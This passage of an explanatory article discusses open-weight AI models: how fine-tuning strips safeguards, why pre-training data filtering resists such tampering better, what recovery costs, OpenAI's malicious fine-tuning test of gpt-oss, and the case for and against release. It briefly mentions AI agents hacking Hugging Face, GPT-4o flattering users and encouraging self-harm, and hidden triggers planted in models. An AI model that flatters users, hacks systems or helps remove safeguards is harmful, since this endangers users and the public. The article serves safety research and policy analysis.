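The counts depend on what researchers look for. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) had already examined 8,608 model repositories from the same site, more than either later count. The numbers also don't measure harm. Many of the models may be near-copies of one another, and some people have good reasons to want them. Gizmodo described a startup, itself called Abliteration, that built a model on the open-weight GLM-5.3 about a month after the Chinese company Z.ai released it. The startup removed many of the safeguards and advertises the result for security testing that other models refuse to do. Over-refusal probably creates some of this demand.

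Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that researchers have found language models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. Hugging Face has removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, which makes it harder to find but doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

### Teaching a model what the filter removed

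Pre-training data filtering resists tampering much better. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien's team trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the biology papers behind WMDP. The test was demanding because the filter's word list came from the same papers, so the imagined attacker had text that closely matched what the models lacked. The team found substantial resistance for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after pre-training had withstood. Other researchers have consistently undone those safeguards within a few hundred steps.

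When O'Brien's team fine-tuned the filtered models on harmless text from Wikipedia, their scores for dangerous biology did not change. A hospital that customised a filtered model would not accidentally restore the virology knowledge that filtering had kept out. Models protected by circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers, quickly lost that protection under the same training.

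The advantage of filtering seems to apply only to knowledge. The team also tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. These models did not consistently resist further training better than models trained on unfiltered text. Teaching a model to be rude or to comply with requests takes few examples, because the model can already produce the words needed.

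Rathi and Radford measured tamper resistance differently, by how much medical text a model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that alters a finished model so that its internal state is scrambled whenever it reads text on the unwanted subject. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing loss masking took three times as many.

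The figure was only 1.5 times for document filtering, the kind O'Brien's team used. This is much smaller than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, though the experiments differ in the subject, the safeguard used for comparison and the measure of recovery. A model may also regain the ability to predict medical prose well before it can answer hard questions. Still, the contrast suggests that how a developer filters could matter a good deal once the weights are public.

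### The price of undoing a filter

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with other safeguards but not much in absolute terms, as O'Brien's team acknowledge. Anyone who can run 100 steps has the equipment and the skill to run thousands more. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six operations per parameter per token, which for this attack gives

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

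operations. The original training used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single run of the attack would cost roughly $50, and in any case less than $100, if the attacker already has suitable text. They also read the experiment less favourably than O'Brien's team do, taking 10,000 steps as the most that it takes to recover the lost performance.

Larger models cost more to retrain. For a model the size of Beam, with 501 billion parameters, the $50 would become about $3,600 if the model needed the same amount of text and used all its parameters on every token. Retraining it would also take many processors working together and someone who could run them. These requirements would deter a casual user but hardly a well-funded group.

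Makers of biological models already rely on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's left out many viral proteins. In October 2026, Maiwald's team published a direct test of this defence in protein language models. They trained models of several sizes without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing sequences. Fine-tuning restored almost all of the lost performance at every size. The most expensive case, a model with 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor and cost between $47 and $79.

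The computation needed for recovery did rise with model size. A model of 650 million parameters needed 9 to 16 times as much as one of 150 million, though it was only a little over four times as large, so it must have needed more text as well. From 650 million to 3 billion parameters, the computation rose another three to six times, but each token took 4.1 times as much, so the extra size alone could explain that second increase. Maiwald and colleagues think the computation required could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Their results are consistent with this but give it little support.

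Even permitted data restored some of the lost ability. When the team fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, the model closed 63% of its original gap in predicting mutations in viral proteins. The result with Wikipedia articles was different, probably because the protein data taught the same skill on closely related material. To find out whether harmless customisation will weaken a filter, a developer should therefore test it with data from neighbouring fields.

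Finding the right text may be the harder part of an attack. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, so filtering them out of a protein model's training data protects little by itself. For weapons knowledge, however, O'Brien's team expect good training text to be a serious bottleneck. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Collecting the dangerous material itself could require tens of thousands of dollars and much expert help.

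Filtering might not keep knowledge out of an open-weight model for long, because only one group has to restore it. A group that collected the missing text could publish it, or retrain the model and share the new weights, and everyone else could use the result without repeating the work. People readily share altered models, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of them. Filtering would still have some value, because it would have delayed misuse and deterred people acting alone.

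### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer deciding whether to release weights should therefore ask what the model could do after someone has removed its safeguards and trained it for harm. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to answer this before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025, by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles known as capture-the-flag challenges.

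They then compared these versions with other models. The maliciously trained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below "High" on its scale of dangerous capabilities in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

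This is a much better test than counting how often the released model refuses harmful questions. It assumes that refusals will fail, and it includes web browsing to account for knowledge the model could look up.

But a test like this shows only what one team managed to get out of a model. O'Brien's team make the same point about their own attacks, which give a lower bound on the worst case. The weights of gpt-oss will still be available when better training methods, data and tools exist, so the worst case can get worse after release. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and only in two fields.

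Another weakness of comparing a new model with existing open ones is that the standard moves with every release. If, for example, ten models in a row each scored 5% higher than the last on some measure of danger, no single step would look big, but together they would raise the level by 63%. A fixed limit avoids this problem. OpenAI's comparison with o3 was closer to a fixed limit, because o3 itself fell below a stated threshold.

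The reassuring result also applies only to gpt-oss. The method can carry over to later models, but each needs its own test. Nobody could infer from the gpt-oss results what Beam, which scored high on laboratory work with viruses, would do after malicious training.

### The case for release

The strongest argument for open weights is that they let outsiders study models. Many of the experiments on refusals described so far needed access to the weights, so outsiders can't repeat them on closed models such as Claude. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. If only the developers could examine such systems, the public would have to rely on their claims about how well the safeguards work.

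Open weights also spread power more widely. A company that offers a model only through its own service can raise the price, change the rules or refuse a customer, and a government can pressure the company. Neither can withdraw a model that people already have on their own machines. The fragility of safety tuning has a benefit here, because users can train out a refusal to criticise a government just as others train out refusals to help with weapons.

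Defenders can use open models as well. After AI agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, argued in its newsletter, The Batch, that the incident was a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. He also accused the makers of closed models of lobbying to hold back competitors. They do have a commercial interest in restrictions, though that doesn't make their warnings wrong. By contrast, Stokel-Walker quotes George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, as warning that frontier capability is now open to anyone, whatever their intentions, "with no guardrails". CrowdStrike sells protection against cyberattacks, so Kurtz has a commercial interest too.

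### The case for caution

Developers can't recall open weights once they have released them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI returned to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading the larger version of gpt-oss from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month. A developer can stop distributing a model, but existing copies still work and their owners can pass them on.

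Open models are also hard to track after release, and nobody can say with confidence how many people use one or for what. People modify a model, others modify the result, and the chain may run through several countries. Anyone along the way can introduce harmful behaviour, such as a hidden trigger that later users won't notice. When something goes wrong, it may be impossible to establish who caused it.

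People can tamper with closed models too. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an API, and researchers removed safeguards that way in several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite. But the company can inspect the training data, test the fine-tuned model and shut it down. It can also fix a weakness for everyone at once, whereas a fix for an open model reaches only the people who choose to install it.

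How much these problems matter depends on what the model can do. A weak model stripped of its safeguards gives a criminal little that they couldn't find in a library, and the benefits to research can easily outweigh the risk. But if the stripped model could guide a beginner through making a weapon, the harm from one misuse could outweigh the benefits of a great deal of research. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models trail closed ones by only 6 to 12 months. If so, a capability that leads a closed developer to add new safeguards could be available in an open model without them a year later.

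A developer can begin with limited access, watch for unexpected uses and publish the weights later, which Casper and colleagues call staged deployment. A mistaken release can't be undone, so making researchers wait some months is reasonable for a model near the frontier. A trial period can't show everything that would happen after release, because trial users face the full set of safeguards and the developer can monitor them. To estimate the effects of release, developers also need to tamper with the model deliberately, as OpenAI did in its test.

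Outsiders can judge a release only if the developer publishes the evidence. Reflection reports unusually openly on Beam, but model cards often give much less. For an open model, the most useful additions would be which subjects the developer filtered out, how much text it removed, and how much further training it took to restore the missing knowledge. A refusal rate measured at release is much less informative because anyone can change it afterwards.
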